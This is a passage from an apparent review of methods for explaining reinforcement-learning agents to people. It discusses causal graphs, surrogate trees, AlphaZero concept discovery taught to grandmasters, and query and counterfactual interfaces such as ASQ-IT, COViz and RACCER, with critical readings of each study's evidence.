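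4. They use the model to estimate the effect of the first variable on the second: effect = f(1, x) − f(0, x). Here f is the predicted change and x holds the remaining variables. On the scale they use, 0 is a variable's average and 1 is one standard deviation above it.
5. They draw an arrow only if the middle 95% of the estimates all fall on the same side of zero.

Suppose the model predicts that red will gain 0.1 heavy units when blue has an average number of ranged units, and lose 0.3 when blue has one standard deviation more. The estimated effect is −0.4. Estimates from all recorded games produce a global graph. A local graph applies the same models to a single state and labels each arrow with the strength of the effect.

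Such an estimate is causal only if x includes everything that influences both variables. Zhang and colleagues assume that it does, and they add elapsed time so that events from the same stage of a game do not appear to cause each other. But unit counts do not include the units' positions. An agent that holds the middle of the map may both build more ranged units and destroy more heavy ones, and the effect of its position would then be wrongly attributed to the ranged units.

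Some arrows also describe something other than the agent. The arrow from blue barracks to blue light units reflects a rule of the game, since only barracks can produce light units. Other arrows may reflect the habits of the opponent, a program that won a MicroRTS competition in 2020.

Eight experienced players of strategy games tried the system. They first wrote down the causal links they saw in a clip and compared them with the global graph. They then predicted what would happen next in different game states, with and without the local graphs. Without the local graphs, they could still browse earlier states and see how much each feature contributed to the agent's choice.

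The experts made 8 correct predictions out of 8 with the graphs and 4 out of 8 in the control condition. Zhang and colleagues warn that they did not design the study for statistically powered comparisons. Each expert took part in both conditions. If each answered one question per condition, four did better with the graphs and four did equally well in both. Chance alone would produce a difference this large, in either direction, about one time in eight. One sample question asked which blue unit would be affected first if red built more heavy units, and people could probably answer it by following the arrows in the graph.

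The experts rated the graphs highly, with averages between 3.75 and 4.75 out of 5, but sometimes found them hard to read. A loop in which blue heavy units and blue ranged units each reduced the number of the other confused one expert. After the experimenter explained it, the expert took the loop to mean "a tradeoff rather than a contradiction". That reading may rest on weak evidence, because both arrows between these two units disappear from the global graph when the threshold in step 5 rises from 95% to 99%.

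### Trees, programs and text

An agent whose policy is already a short set of rules needs little translation into human terms. One way to build such an agent is to train a differentiable decision tree. During training, each test in the tree outputs a value between no and yes, so the training algorithm can adjust the test gradually. Engineers then replace these graded tests with ordinary yes-or-no tests and use the resulting tree as the policy.

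Designers still have to decide how to present the rules. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, compared four formats for the rules that control a simulated car on a motorway: a tree diagram, a paragraph of text, a simplified and indented version of the text, and a program of if-else statements. All four came from the same tree, so any difference between the groups came from the format and not from missing or false information. The tree had three levels of tests and was one of 200 policies that people had specified in earlier work.

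The study had 231 participants. They watched a one-minute video of the car, predicted its next moves in four short clips, and rated their confidence. They then repeated the predictions with one of the explanations. The main score rewards people for being confident when right and penalises them for being confident when wrong:

score = Σ c_after δ_after − Σ c_before δ_before

Here δ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and c is confidence, from 0.2 to 1. Someone who goes from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.4.

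People predicted best with the tree. While they could see the explanation, those with the tree answered about 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than those with the simplified text, and 1.1 more than those with the basic text. Both the tree and the program beat the simplified text on the score that includes confidence. Yet people rated the simplified text as significantly more useful than the tree or the program. They found the program the hardest to use, and one called it "functionally useless". Trust in the car did not differ significantly between formats.

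The more computer science experience people had, the worse both kinds of text did compared with the program or the tree, although only 46 participants reported any experience, and they rated it themselves. Whether people considered themselves visual or verbal learners made no significant difference. In the first video, half the participants saw the car crash, while the others saw it finish safely under the same policy. Seeing the crash gave people a worse attitude to the explained agent but did not affect their predictions.

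Tambwekar and Gombolay conclude that interfaces should adapt explanations to the user. Their results suggest that letting people choose the format themselves would be a mistake, since many would pick the one that helped them least. They cite a system by Silva and colleagues that weighed users' preferences against their performance. People followed bad advice less often with this system than with one that used preferences alone.

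A three-level tree contains at most seven tests, too few to describe most agents. Designers can instead train a readable surrogate model to imitate a neural network, as in PolicyExplainer. *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) applies this approach to agents that learn from pixels. The researchers run a trained agent for 1,000 games and record its actions. A network reduces each set of Atari screens to 16 numbers, and the researchers fit a decision tree, a linear regression and a logistic regression to predict the agent's action from those numbers. They also calculate how much each number contributed to the agent's choices, but use this only for analysis.

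In Ms Pacman, the trees scored almost exactly as many points as two of the agents they copied. The third agent always chose the same action, so copying it was trivial. Linear regression did worst in most settings because it treats action codes as quantities. In Lunar Lander, 1 means firing the left engine, 2 the main engine and 3 the right engine, so when left and right are about equally likely, the model may predict a value near 2 and fire the main engine.

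Fifty people took part in the user study, which used a tree from Ms Pacman. In the comprehension task, they received values for some of the 16 numbers in four game states and had to work out the tree's action. Qian and colleagues recorded their accuracy and response time and asked them to rate their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The design also included a trust task in which people compared clips of the original agent with clips of the tree.

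Even perfect answers to the comprehension task would show only that people can follow a tree, because the correct answer was the tree's action, not the agent's. The task also did not compare trees with any other format. The published materials are not quite consistent, since the questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12 but the published tree tests feature 13 first. The printed trees also have only three levels, whereas the trees that matched the agents' scores were larger.

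A more basic difficulty is that the features have no human meaning. Qian and colleagues used a language model to explain one decision in plain language, and its explanation was that the agent took action 7 because feature 13 was above its threshold and two others were below theirs. A player learns nothing from this about ghosts or pills. The researchers acknowledge the problem and hope that models trained on both images and text can supply meaningful features. The trees for Lunar Lander are much easier to understand because they test quantities such as the speed of descent.

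### Who supplies the vocabulary

Unlike the Atari trees, most of the other methods use a human vocabulary, which experts wrote in advance. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this dependence on human input as a general limitation of concept-based methods, which typically need either a predefined list of concepts or data that people have labelled with them. It proposes explaining agents through representative examples instead.

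Preparing a vocabulary takes work, but the bigger problem is that experts may leave out a concept the agent uses. If their vocabulary for the ball agent covers only which ball is nearer and which is worth more, no explanation can mention that the agent discounts delayed rewards. Users could not tell that a concept was missing, because the explanations would still read well. The agent may also use concepts that people do not have, as research on chess suggests, and experts could not list those.

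Zhang and colleagues describe a procedure that makes omissions less likely. Several experts watch a varied sample of games, including failures and rare events, and independently propose variables. They then discuss their disagreements while looking at the relevant clips, so one person can change the result by pointing to a case where a variable fails. Finally, they vote on each variable, weighting their votes by confidence. If two experts accept a variable with confidence 0.5 and 0.6 and a third rejects it with confidence 0.9, its score is 1.1 / 2.0 = 0.55. The researchers keep the variable if its score exceeds a threshold they set beforehand. The procedure should catch variables that one expert overlooks, unless the others overlook them too.

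Users can also define the concepts used in explanations. Saulières describes a method by Sreedharan and colleagues in which the system learns to recognise these concepts. When the user proposes a different sequence of actions, the system explains that it would fail, break a rule or have a higher cost than the agent's own. For example, moving left might fail because there is a skull on the left. The explanations use terms the user understands, but a user who does not know the task well may not know which concepts to define. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses the related problem of choosing the concepts that matter for an agent's decisions.

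### Surrogates and faithfulness

Even with a good vocabulary, an explanation may describe something other than the agent. Zhang and colleagues call their graphs surrogates for the policy's behaviour. They say the graphs should match what the agent did in the recorded games but do not recover "the agent's internal reasoning or neural computations".

With a discount of 0.9, the ball agent goes for a far ball worth 4 over a near ball worth 2 if it can reach the far ball within seven steps. A surrogate tree could capture this with one test, which picks the far ball if it is at most seven steps away and the near ball otherwise. If every recorded game had balls worth 4 and 2, the tree would match the agent perfectly in those games. But if the agent had also trained with other rewards and someone made the far ball worth 6, the agent would go up to eleven steps for it, since 6 × 0.9¹⁰ is 2.09. The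 tree would still predict that the agent takes the near ball whenever the far one is more than seven steps away, and the recorded games could not reveal this error because the far ball was always worth 4 in them.

A surrogate can also differ from the agent in situations that the records do cover. For one of the Lunar Lander agents in the ReShap experiments, the decision tree matched the agent's action in 78% of states and the logistic regression in 73%. The tree earned 46% of the agent's return. The logistic regression earned 198%, so it was clearly following a different policy. Qian and colleagues treat return as the main measure and agreement with the agent's actions as secondary. That is sensible when the surrogate will replace the agent, but a good return does not make the surrogate a better explanation of the agent.

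People usually defend surrogates by arguing that users mostly want to predict behaviour, and that a model that matches behaviour is enough for this. The argument is reasonable for someone who works beside an agent in familiar conditions, but much weaker for a developer who has to know what the agent will do after a change, or for a doctor whose next patient is unlike those in the records.

Using a tree as the actual policy removes the problem, because the policy and the explanation are then the same thing. If the one-test tree were the ball agent's policy, it would be a faithful explanation, and the agent really would ignore a ball worth 6 that was nine steps away. However, the policy then has to be simple enough for people to read.

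When a neural network performs much better than any readable policy, designers can still test the surrogate in situations outside the recorded games. They can change one thing at a time, such as the value of the far ball, and compare the surrogate's prediction with the agent's choice. An interface could then warn users about the kinds of situations where the two disagreed.

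## Teaching people the agent's own concepts: the case of chess

Experts cannot explain an agent using a concept that none of them has. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) argues that this limits any attempt to describe an agent in familiar terms. It distinguishes between knowledge that people and machines share, knowledge that only people have, and knowledge that only machines have. Its example of machine-only knowledge is a move by the Go-playing program AlphaGo that surprised commentators and its opponent, Lee Sedol, in 2016. If agents have such knowledge, people have to learn it, because no existing human concept expresses it.

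Using a familiar word for a network's concept can also hide how that concept differs from the human one. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, a 2025 paper, gives the example of a direction in a network's activations that looks like "sentiment". The direction probably differs from human sentiment in systematic ways, and a new word would remind researchers of this.

A superhuman agent may win by calculating more, not by knowing something that people don't. Chess is a good test because players have written down their ideas for centuries and AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned the game without them. It trained only by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each move and an expected result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations before choosing a move.

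### Probing for concepts that people already have

Before anyone looked for unfamiliar concepts, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, checked whether the network contained familiar ones. They used linear probes, which are simple formulas that try to read a concept off the network's activations:

1. Write the concept as a function that gives a number for any position. For example, it might give 1 if the player to move has both bishops and 0 otherwise. Many of the functions came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, and the researchers wrote another 116.
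2. Feed up to 100,000 positions from human games into the network and record the activations z at one layer.
3. Find weights w and a constant b so that w · z + b comes as close as possible to the concept's value, with a penalty that keeps most weights at zero. Yes-or-no concepts need an extra step that turns the result into a probability. The network itself does not change.
4. Test the formula on new positions.

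They repeated this for every layer and for many stages of training. As a check, they fitted probes to the raw board and to an untrained network. Many concepts were hard to read from either, and became readable only after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Training therefore made these concepts much easier to extract, although AlphaZero had never seen a human game.

A successful probe doesn't show that the network uses the concept. Suppose the ball agent's network records which ball is on the left, and the nearer ball is always on the left in the test positions. A probe for "nearer" would work perfectly, even if the network never compared distances. AlphaZero's network seems to contain information it doesn't use. McGrath and colleagues could read a Stockfish measure called "imbalance" from early layers but not from the last layer before the outputs, and it contributed almost nothing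 to predictions of AlphaZero's evaluation. They say in a 2021 preprint of the study that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

Schut and colleagues later experimented with concepts that people had labelled. When they shifted the network's activations slightly towards a concept's direction, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is better evidence that the network uses those concepts, but it doesn't cover the new concepts described below.

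Probes can only find concepts that researchers think to test for. For most of the concepts tested, probe accuracy stopped rising about halfway through the network, so the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something researchers had not tested for.

### From rejected lines of play to a new concept

Schut and colleagues looked for concepts in those later layers without starting from a list. They assumed that a concept may explain why AlphaZero's search chooses one line of play over another, and that a direction in the activations represents that concept.

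1. Take positions from AlphaZero's games in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, prefer different moves. These positions probably involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. From the search, take the preferred line and several rejected ones. Ignore rejected lines that AlphaZero considered about as good.
3. Look for a list of weights v, called a concept vector, that scores the preferred line at least as high as the rejected ones at every step.

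In symbols, the third step is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every step t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations at step t of the preferred and rejected lines, and ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping this sum small sets most weights to zero. For a concept that the plan avoids, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed.

A vector of zeros would satisfy this formula, so a working program also has to enforce a minimum gap between the two scores. Suppose a layer has three units, with activations of (0.9, 0.2, 0.5) in the preferred line and (0.4, 0.2, 0.6) in the rejected one. If the gap must be at least 1, the smallest solution is (2, 0, 0), which gives scores of 1.8 and 0.8. The concept would then be whatever the first unit responds to.

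The main layer that Schut and colleagues studied has 16,384 units, and a single position provides few inequalities, so many vectors will satisfy them by chance. The method therefore relies on two filters.

The first filter tests whether a concept can be taught to another network. The researchers collect other positions where the vector's inequalities hold, which they call prototypes. They split these at random into a training set and a test set. The student is an earlier version of AlphaZero that chooses the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. It learns to imitate the final version on the training set, and the researchers check how often the two agree on the test set. For comparison, they teach another student with random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

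The second filter is for novelty. The researchers try to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation that occur in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns that occur in human games. They keep the vector only if AlphaZero's patterns give the smaller error, however many patterns they use. This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. Out of every 10,000 candidates, about 175 would pass both filters.

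A vector can pass the novelty filter because it describes a kind of position that people rarely reach, even if any grandmaster would know what to do there. The first filter also let through more than specific concepts, since the prototypes seem to have taught good play in general as well. Students taught with them improved more than the comparison students even on random positions.

### Four grandmasters

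Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to four of the world's best players. In their 2023 preprint, they thank Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, but do not say which player got which score. Kramnik had co-written the probing study and assessed AlphaZero's games for it, so at least one player already knew AlphaZero's style.

Each player worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each phase. In phase 1, they chose a move in each position. In phase 2, they saw the same positions again with AlphaZero's move and the continuations it had calculated. In phase 3, they chose moves in new positions for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

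| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

All four improved, and their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Schut and colleagues report a statistically significant average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small. Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2. If each concept counts as one observation, any set of whole-puzzle changes that fits these figures has a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain might still be significant, but not by a wide margin. If we count only whether scores rose or fell, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 about one time in nine. The researchers call the study a proof of concept.

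### Puzzles as an interface

The interface in this study was a chess diagram and, in phase 2, some lines of moves. Schut and colleagues did not name or describe the concepts to players, or tell them which puzzles belonged together. They also did not point out which move in a line mattered most, although they note that some moves matter much more than others. Leaving out descriptions avoids the risk of a misleading one, but players had to work out the common idea themselves. The researchers chose top grandmasters partly because they expected such players to be able to do this.

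In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, tempting the opponent to chase it away with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The pawn's advance weakens the opponent's king, and in one continuation this makes it worthwhile for AlphaZero to give up its queen for two lesser pieces. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero prepared to advance a pawn in front of its own king. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept in phase 1 and two of the four in phase 3.

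Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to improve one's own pieces and restrict the opponent's. They concede that it is not immediately clear what the two puzzles have in common. If they can't say exactly what the concept is, it is hard to show that the player learned it.

The players might instead have learned something more general. A player who gets 12 puzzles wrong and then sees 12 surprising solutions has good reason to distrust the natural move next time. One grandmaster, after seeing AlphaZero's quiet alternative to a bishop sacrifice, called their own choice "too emotional", which sounds like a lesson about style. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility, but argue that top players are less susceptible because they routinely look for unusual ideas. This is reasonable, but the same players missed three-quarters of AlphaZero's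 moves in phase 1.

The study had no control group, which could have helped settle the matter. The researchers could have compared concept-specific teaching with random positions for people, as they did for the student networks. They could also have tested each player on a concept that only another player had studied. Learning something general would raise scores on both concepts, while learning a specific concept would mainly raise scores on the one studied.

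*The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, a 2026 paper, cites a stricter standard from the computer scientist Donald Michie. He called machine learning "ultra-strong" if the machine can teach people what it has learned and they then do measurably better than they could have without its teaching. The grandmasters improved, but there was no comparison group, so nobody knows how well they would have done after the same amount of practice without AlphaZero's solutions.

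The scoring may also have understated what the players learned. In phase 3, they often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments but chose another. Some puzzles were poor tests. In one drawn position, several moves were equally good, but only AlphaZero's counted as correct.

### Where people and AlphaZero part ways

The players' comments suggest several reasons why AlphaZero plays differently. Its moves often broke the rules of thumb that chess players learn, such as developing their pieces and getting the king to safety early. It gave less weight to the value of pieces and more to space and activity, and it switched readily from one side of the board to the other. In one position where most players would press an attack on the king, AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side. According to Schut and colleagues, this was the only way to keep an advantage.

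Other differences come from how AlphaZero was trained. Its training did not reward faster wins, so it often chose slow ones, whereas people simplify a winning position to save energy and reduce the risk of error. AlphaZero also learned by playing an equally strong opponent. In one drawn endgame it forced the draw at once, which a grandmaster called "Practically definitely a wrong move" because other moves carried no risk and gave a human opponent chances to make mistakes.

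People should not adopt every such difference. A player who learns AlphaZero's preference for forcing draws understands the agent better but will probably win fewer games against people. Some of AlphaZero's moves are also safe only for a player who can calculate as far ahead as it does. Matching AlphaZero's move is therefore a fair test of whether someone can predict the agent, but a less reliable one of whether they have improved at chess.

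### Evidence from larger studies

No larger or controlled version of the grandmaster study seems to have appeared by late 2026. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) points out that Schut and colleagues used only standard chess. It studies a different network, which plays at grandmaster level in standard chess but much closer to amateur level in Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting position. Concepts taken from such a network might be of little use in unfamiliar positions.

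The best controlled evidence that people can learn an unfamiliar strategy from a reinforcement learning agent comes from a task much simpler than chess. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2025) asked 1,155 people to collect points by making ten moves through a network of links. The best strategy was to accept early losses to reach links worth 400 points each. A deep Q-learning agent found it within five minutes, after training on 1,000 networks.

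The researchers divided participants into 30 groups, each with five generations. In half the groups, three of the eight players in the first generation were agents. People in later generations saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation, picked one to learn from, and watched and copied that player's moves. They then had to solve new networks, so memorising a route would not help.

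In the groups without agents, only one of 600 people discovered the strategy. In 9 of the 15 groups with agents, some people in every later generation still used it after the agents were gone. About 30% to 50% of people in those later generations described the strategy in writing. Unlike the grandmaster study, this experiment had a proper control group and showed that many people could say what they had learned. But "take losses early" is easy to put into words once someone has seen it, so the experiment provides little evidence about concepts that are hard to describe.

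Professional Go offers evidence on a larger scale, but without a control. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled parts of the board depended on one another in games from 1980 to 2026. This "tension" rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016, bringing professional play closer to that of neural engines. But the rise had begun around 2008, so AlphaGo can't fully explain it. Players had also trained with engines for years, so the change doesn't show that a few example positions would have the same effect.

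Better examples might help people who are not grandmasters. In *Discovering High-Quality Chess Puzzles with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Nie, Badrinath and colleagues (2026) used records of 1.5 billion puzzle attempts to learn which puzzles help players improve. From past records, they estimate that their selection would serve beginners better than the puzzle website's existing method, but they did not run a trial. The puzzles teach ordinary chess tactics rather than the agent's own concepts. Still, the same approach could improve on the method of Schut and colleagues, who judged whether a concept was teachable by what another network learned from it.

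Explanations in words do not reliably solve the problem either. *When Models Know More Than They Can Explain* (2025) reports a study of 118 people who worked with language models rather than game-playing agents. Participants discussed with a model how to solve a problem, then had to carry out the solution alone. They generally did this better after working with models that scored higher on benchmarks, but there were some clear exceptions.

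Naming a machine's concept may not be enough for people to understand it. The 2025 paper *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* describes training new words into a language model to stand for particular concepts, then asking the model what the words meant. Some of its answers looked odd or irrelevant to people, yet putting them in a prompt produced the intended behaviour.

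*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) suggests giving a concept a new name and teaching it through conversation. In its hypothetical example, a version of AlphaZero built on a language model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37". The model works out what the player already understands, sets puzzles slightly beyond that level, and answers questions. The grandmasters, by contrast, could not ask AlphaZero what was wrong with their moves.

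## Letting people question the agent

Most of the displays, including the grandmasters' chess puzzles, don't let users ask questions, because a designer decided in advance what each one would explain. In *ASQ-IT*, Amitai, Amir and Avni (2025) argue that such explanations reflect what researchers consider relevant, and they point to social science research that treats explanation as a dialogue. They would let users choose what to ask, since no fixed display can answer every question.

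People who watch the ball agent pass the near ball might want to know quite different things:

- "When does it do this?" An answer describes or shows the situations in which the agent heads for the far ball.
- "Why not that?" An answer compares the far ball, which the agent values at 3.24, with the near one, which it values at 2.
- "What would have to differ?" The agent would take the near ball if the far one were eight steps away, or if its reward were below about 2.47.
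- "Why does it keep doing this?" This question concerns a habit over many runs, and the answer may lie in the rewards or in the training.

A chart of Q-values helps with "why not that?" but not much with the others.

### From a form to a clip

Some systems answer "when" questions in text, including the one that Boggess and colleagues built for teams of agents. ASQ-IT answers them with video clips:

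1. Before anyone asks a question, the researchers run the agent many times and record every frame.
2. An expert chooses a set of yes-or-no properties, such as "in lane 1" or "behind another car". A program marks which of them hold in each frame.
3. The user fills in a form with drop-down menus. It covers how the clip should start, how it should end and, optionally, a property that must stay the same or change in between.
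4. The system turns the form into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time.
5. It converts the formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads frames one at a time and signals when a sequence fits.
6. It reads the recording forwards to find where a matching clip ends, then backwards from there to find where it starts.

Suppose a user wants to see the car move from lane 1 to lane 4 while staying behind another car. The formula is

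lane 1 ∧ behind ∧ X(behind U lane 4)

where ∧ means "and", X means "from the next frame on" and U means "until". If the car is in lane 1 in frames 2 and 3, reaches lane 4 in frame 6 and is behind another car throughout, the forward reading stops at frame 6. The backward reading stops at frame 3, so the clip runs from frame 3 to frame 6. The whole process takes about two seconds, most of it spent building the automaton.

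In early trials, people typed requests in their own words, but many requests, such as "The Frog can hop away from vehicles," were too vague to search for. The drop-down menus prevent this and still allow 30,000 queries about the driving agent. However, users can only ask about properties that the expert included. Several wanted to specify the car's speed or its distance from other cars, which the form did not allow.

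Amitai and colleagues first tested whether lay people could use the form. They recruited 40 people online and analysed the answers of 38. After about ten minutes of training, participants answered six multiple-choice questions that asked them to match queries to clips or descriptions. They did better than guessing on all six, and about 90% answered correctly on four of them. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from ignoring the condition on the middle of the clip. The questions tested whether people could read queries, but did not measure what they learned about the driver.

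In the second study, 13 graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning did a debugging task. The researchers built cars that drove normally until a certain event triggered a different policy. One car, for example, began trying to hit other cars once it was in lane 2 and directly above another car on the screen. Eight students looked for the trigger with ASQ-IT, and five watched clips that HIGHLIGHTS had selected.

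Four of the eight ASQ-IT users correctly named the exact trigger in their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers. Amitai and colleagues did not test this difference for significance, and a gap at least this large in ASQ-IT's favour would occur by chance about one time in three. The groups also started out differently. After two example clips, four of the five HIGHLIGHTS viewers had the exact trigger among their hypotheses, compared with two of the eight ASQ-IT users. Three of those four HIGHLIGHTS viewers later replaced it with a vaguer answer.

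The students' methods are more informative than their scores. Students using ASQ-IT could search for each suspected trigger, see what followed, and look for counterexamples. Students using HIGHLIGHTS had to wait for a relevant clip to appear. One of them said that even 100 more videos would not help, because the task was to refute a hypothesis and the clips kept showing the same behaviour.

ASQ-IT can mislead people about what a query does. One student added an end condition to challenge the car, hoping to see it fail, and the experimenter had to explain that a query only filters recordings. Amitai and colleagues acknowledge that someone who wants only a general impression of an agent may find the form needlessly demanding. They suggest starting with a HIGHLIGHTS summary and asking questions afterwards, which seems sensible because people can't ask about odd behaviour until they have seen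 it.

### Why not another action?

Many "why" questions contain an unspoken comparison. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks why their barn caught fire. "Because it had oxygen in it" is true but useless, because the neighbours' barns had oxygen too. A contrastive explanation identifies why one thing happened instead of what the person expected.

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* presents COViz, which shows what the agent's second-best action would have led to. At each state in a recorded run, the program forces the agent to take that action, lets it follow its own policy for a few more steps, then returns to the original state. Viewers see both futures in one clip, with a red car splitting off from the agent's green one. To choose which clips to show, the program scores each state by

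|V(last state after the chosen action) − V(last state after the other action)|

where V is the agent's estimate of the total discounted reward it will get from a state onwards.

The ball agent shows a weakness of this method. Its second-best action at the start is to wait, but it then heads for the far ball anyway, so the clip would never show the near ball. The researchers noticed that their driving agents could also quickly undo a single forced action. They suggest forcing several actions in a row or letting users pick the alternative.

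One study tested COViz with and without reward bars, which break down the agent's expected reward by type. Participants watched cars that received different rewards for speed, changing lanes and keeping to the right, and judged which of two rewards mattered more for each car. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Display | First study (115 people, one display each) | Second study (49 people, three displays each) |
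|---|---|---|
| Selected scenes only | 31% | not tested |
| COViz | 42% | 40% |
| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination did significantly better than either display alone in both studies. Practice may have contributed in the second study, where the combination was always shown last, but it can't explain the result in the first. The two displays seem to complement each other, since the bars show what the agent expects and the clips show where each action leads. But 26 of the 49 people in the second study ranked the combination last.

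The absolute scores are less impressive. The published example question offers two answers, so guessing should get about 50% right. Unless the questionnaire had more options, people who saw only one of the displays did worse than guessing, although the paper describes both displays as better than chance.

A 2022 study gives some idea of when contrast helps. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, answer "why not" questions in words. Alongside the agent, they train a separate model for each source of reward c, such as the goal or a dangerous object:

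U_c(s,a) = |r_c| + γ max U_c(s′,a′)

This resembles a Q-value, but the absolute value turns a penalty into a measure of how strongly a danger affects a place. When a user asks why the agent did not go down, the program simulates both routes and compares the average influence of each source along them. It then fills in a sentence saying, for example, that the lower route passes near dangerous blue obstacles and going up feels safer.

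In the study, 81 participants predicted whether an agent would go up or down in three small mazes. After each prediction, they saw the agent's choice and, in three of the four groups, an explanation. The researchers decided which objects were dangerous only after the first prediction, so that everyone got that prediction wrong and had something to correct. They scored the other two predictions.

| Explanation | People who got both predictions right |
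|---|---|
| Sentence about goals and dangers | 18 of 21 |
| Average Q-value of each route | 14 of 21 |
| Map of the agent's values | 12 of 19 |
| None | 11 of 20 |

Only the difference between the sentences and no explanation was significant, although the abstract suggests an advantage over the other explanations too. The Q-value explanation was also contrastive, since it gave a number for each route. If the sentences really are better, it is probably because they name something people can look for in the next maze. Learning that one route scores 9.85 and the other 9.69 doesn't help much there. The study did not compare the same explanation with and without a contrast, so its results don't show how much the contrast contributed.

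The sentences also describe the additional models rather than the agent. The models' combined values predicted the agent's action 72% of the time overall, and 83% of the time in places where at least one source had a strong influence.

### What would have to differ?

A designer can also change the situation, rather than the action, until the agent acts differently. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) does this with pictures. In one Pacman example, the agent takes a detour to reach a pill. In the altered picture there is no ghost and the agent goes straight to the pill, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost and had not missed the shorter route.

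To make such pictures, the researchers sort frames from recorded games by the action the agent chose. They train one neural network to turn a frame from one group into one that would belong to another. A second network learns to detect pictures that look fake or belong to the wrong group. The first network must also turn each altered picture back into the original, which discourages unnecessary changes.

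When the researchers fed the altered pictures to the agents, 46% to 70% of the pictures produced the intended action, depending on the agent, compared with 17% to 28% for an earlier method by Olson and colleagues. So even with the newer method, at least three in ten pictures incorrectly showed what would change the agent's action.

In their user study, 81 participants remained after exclusions. Each saw five scenes from each of three Pacman agents and picked the objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy. People averaged 1.65 out of 3 points with the new altered pictures, 1.18 with the older ones and 0.8 with none. The new pictures did significantly better than both alternatives. The exclusions may have contributed to this advantage, because the researchers removed people who never looked at the altered pictures, a rule that could not apply to the group without any. They excluded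 seven of the 30 people who had the new pictures and nobody from that group.

A small change to a picture can be a large change in the game. Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *RACCER*, use a game in which the agent must shoot a dragon but trees and walls can block the shot. Deleting a wall changes little on the screen, but the agent would have to chop the wall down or walk around it. RACCER therefore considers only situations that the agent can reach from where it is. It builds a tree of possible action sequences and keeps those that end with the agent choosing the action the user asked about. From these it picks the one with the lowest total

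L = R + F + S

Here R is the length of the sequence, scaled to between 0 and 1. F is 1 minus the probability that the agent would take those actions itself. For two actions with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, F is 1 − (0.8 × 0.5) = 0.6. S is the probability that random events, such as a tree growing back, would stop the agent from choosing the desired action at the end.

RACCER found an answer for 75% of the questions in the dragon game. Every answer led to the desired action, because RACCER discards any that don't. In nearly two-thirds of the cases where it found no answer, a well-trained agent would never have taken the action in question. GANterfactual-RL always produced an answer, but only 58% of its answers led to the desired action, and 24% showed situations that broke the rules of the game. The comparison is a little unfair to GANterfactual-RL, which was designed for images.

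Gajcin and Dusparic then compared the two methods in a study of 121 people, who studied ten scenes from each of two agents and predicted what each agent would do in ten more. Accuracy was 76.2% with RACCER and 70.9% with GANterfactual-RL. The difference was statistically significant but amounts to about one more correct prediction in 20. The study had no group without explanations, so it is unclear how much either method helped.

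*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) presents explanations designed for people who can't retrain an agent but may be able to rearrange its surroundings. The agent learns a world model, which predicts the next state from the current state and an action. A reverse world model, trained on the same records in reverse order, predicts the earlier state from an action and the state that followed. When a user names the action they wanted, the forward model predicts where it would have led, and the reverse model then generates what the world should have looked like beforehand.

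In the study, 70 people watched an agent fail to make coffee in a simple game world with invented recipes. Someone had moved, blocked or removed an object, and participants had to identify the object and what had happened to it, choosing from 16 possible answers. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 people also saw what the agent had expected in each snapshot. Those 37 answered correctly 64.9% of the time, compared with 26.5% for the others. They also reported less mental effort and more trust, and took about as long as the others.

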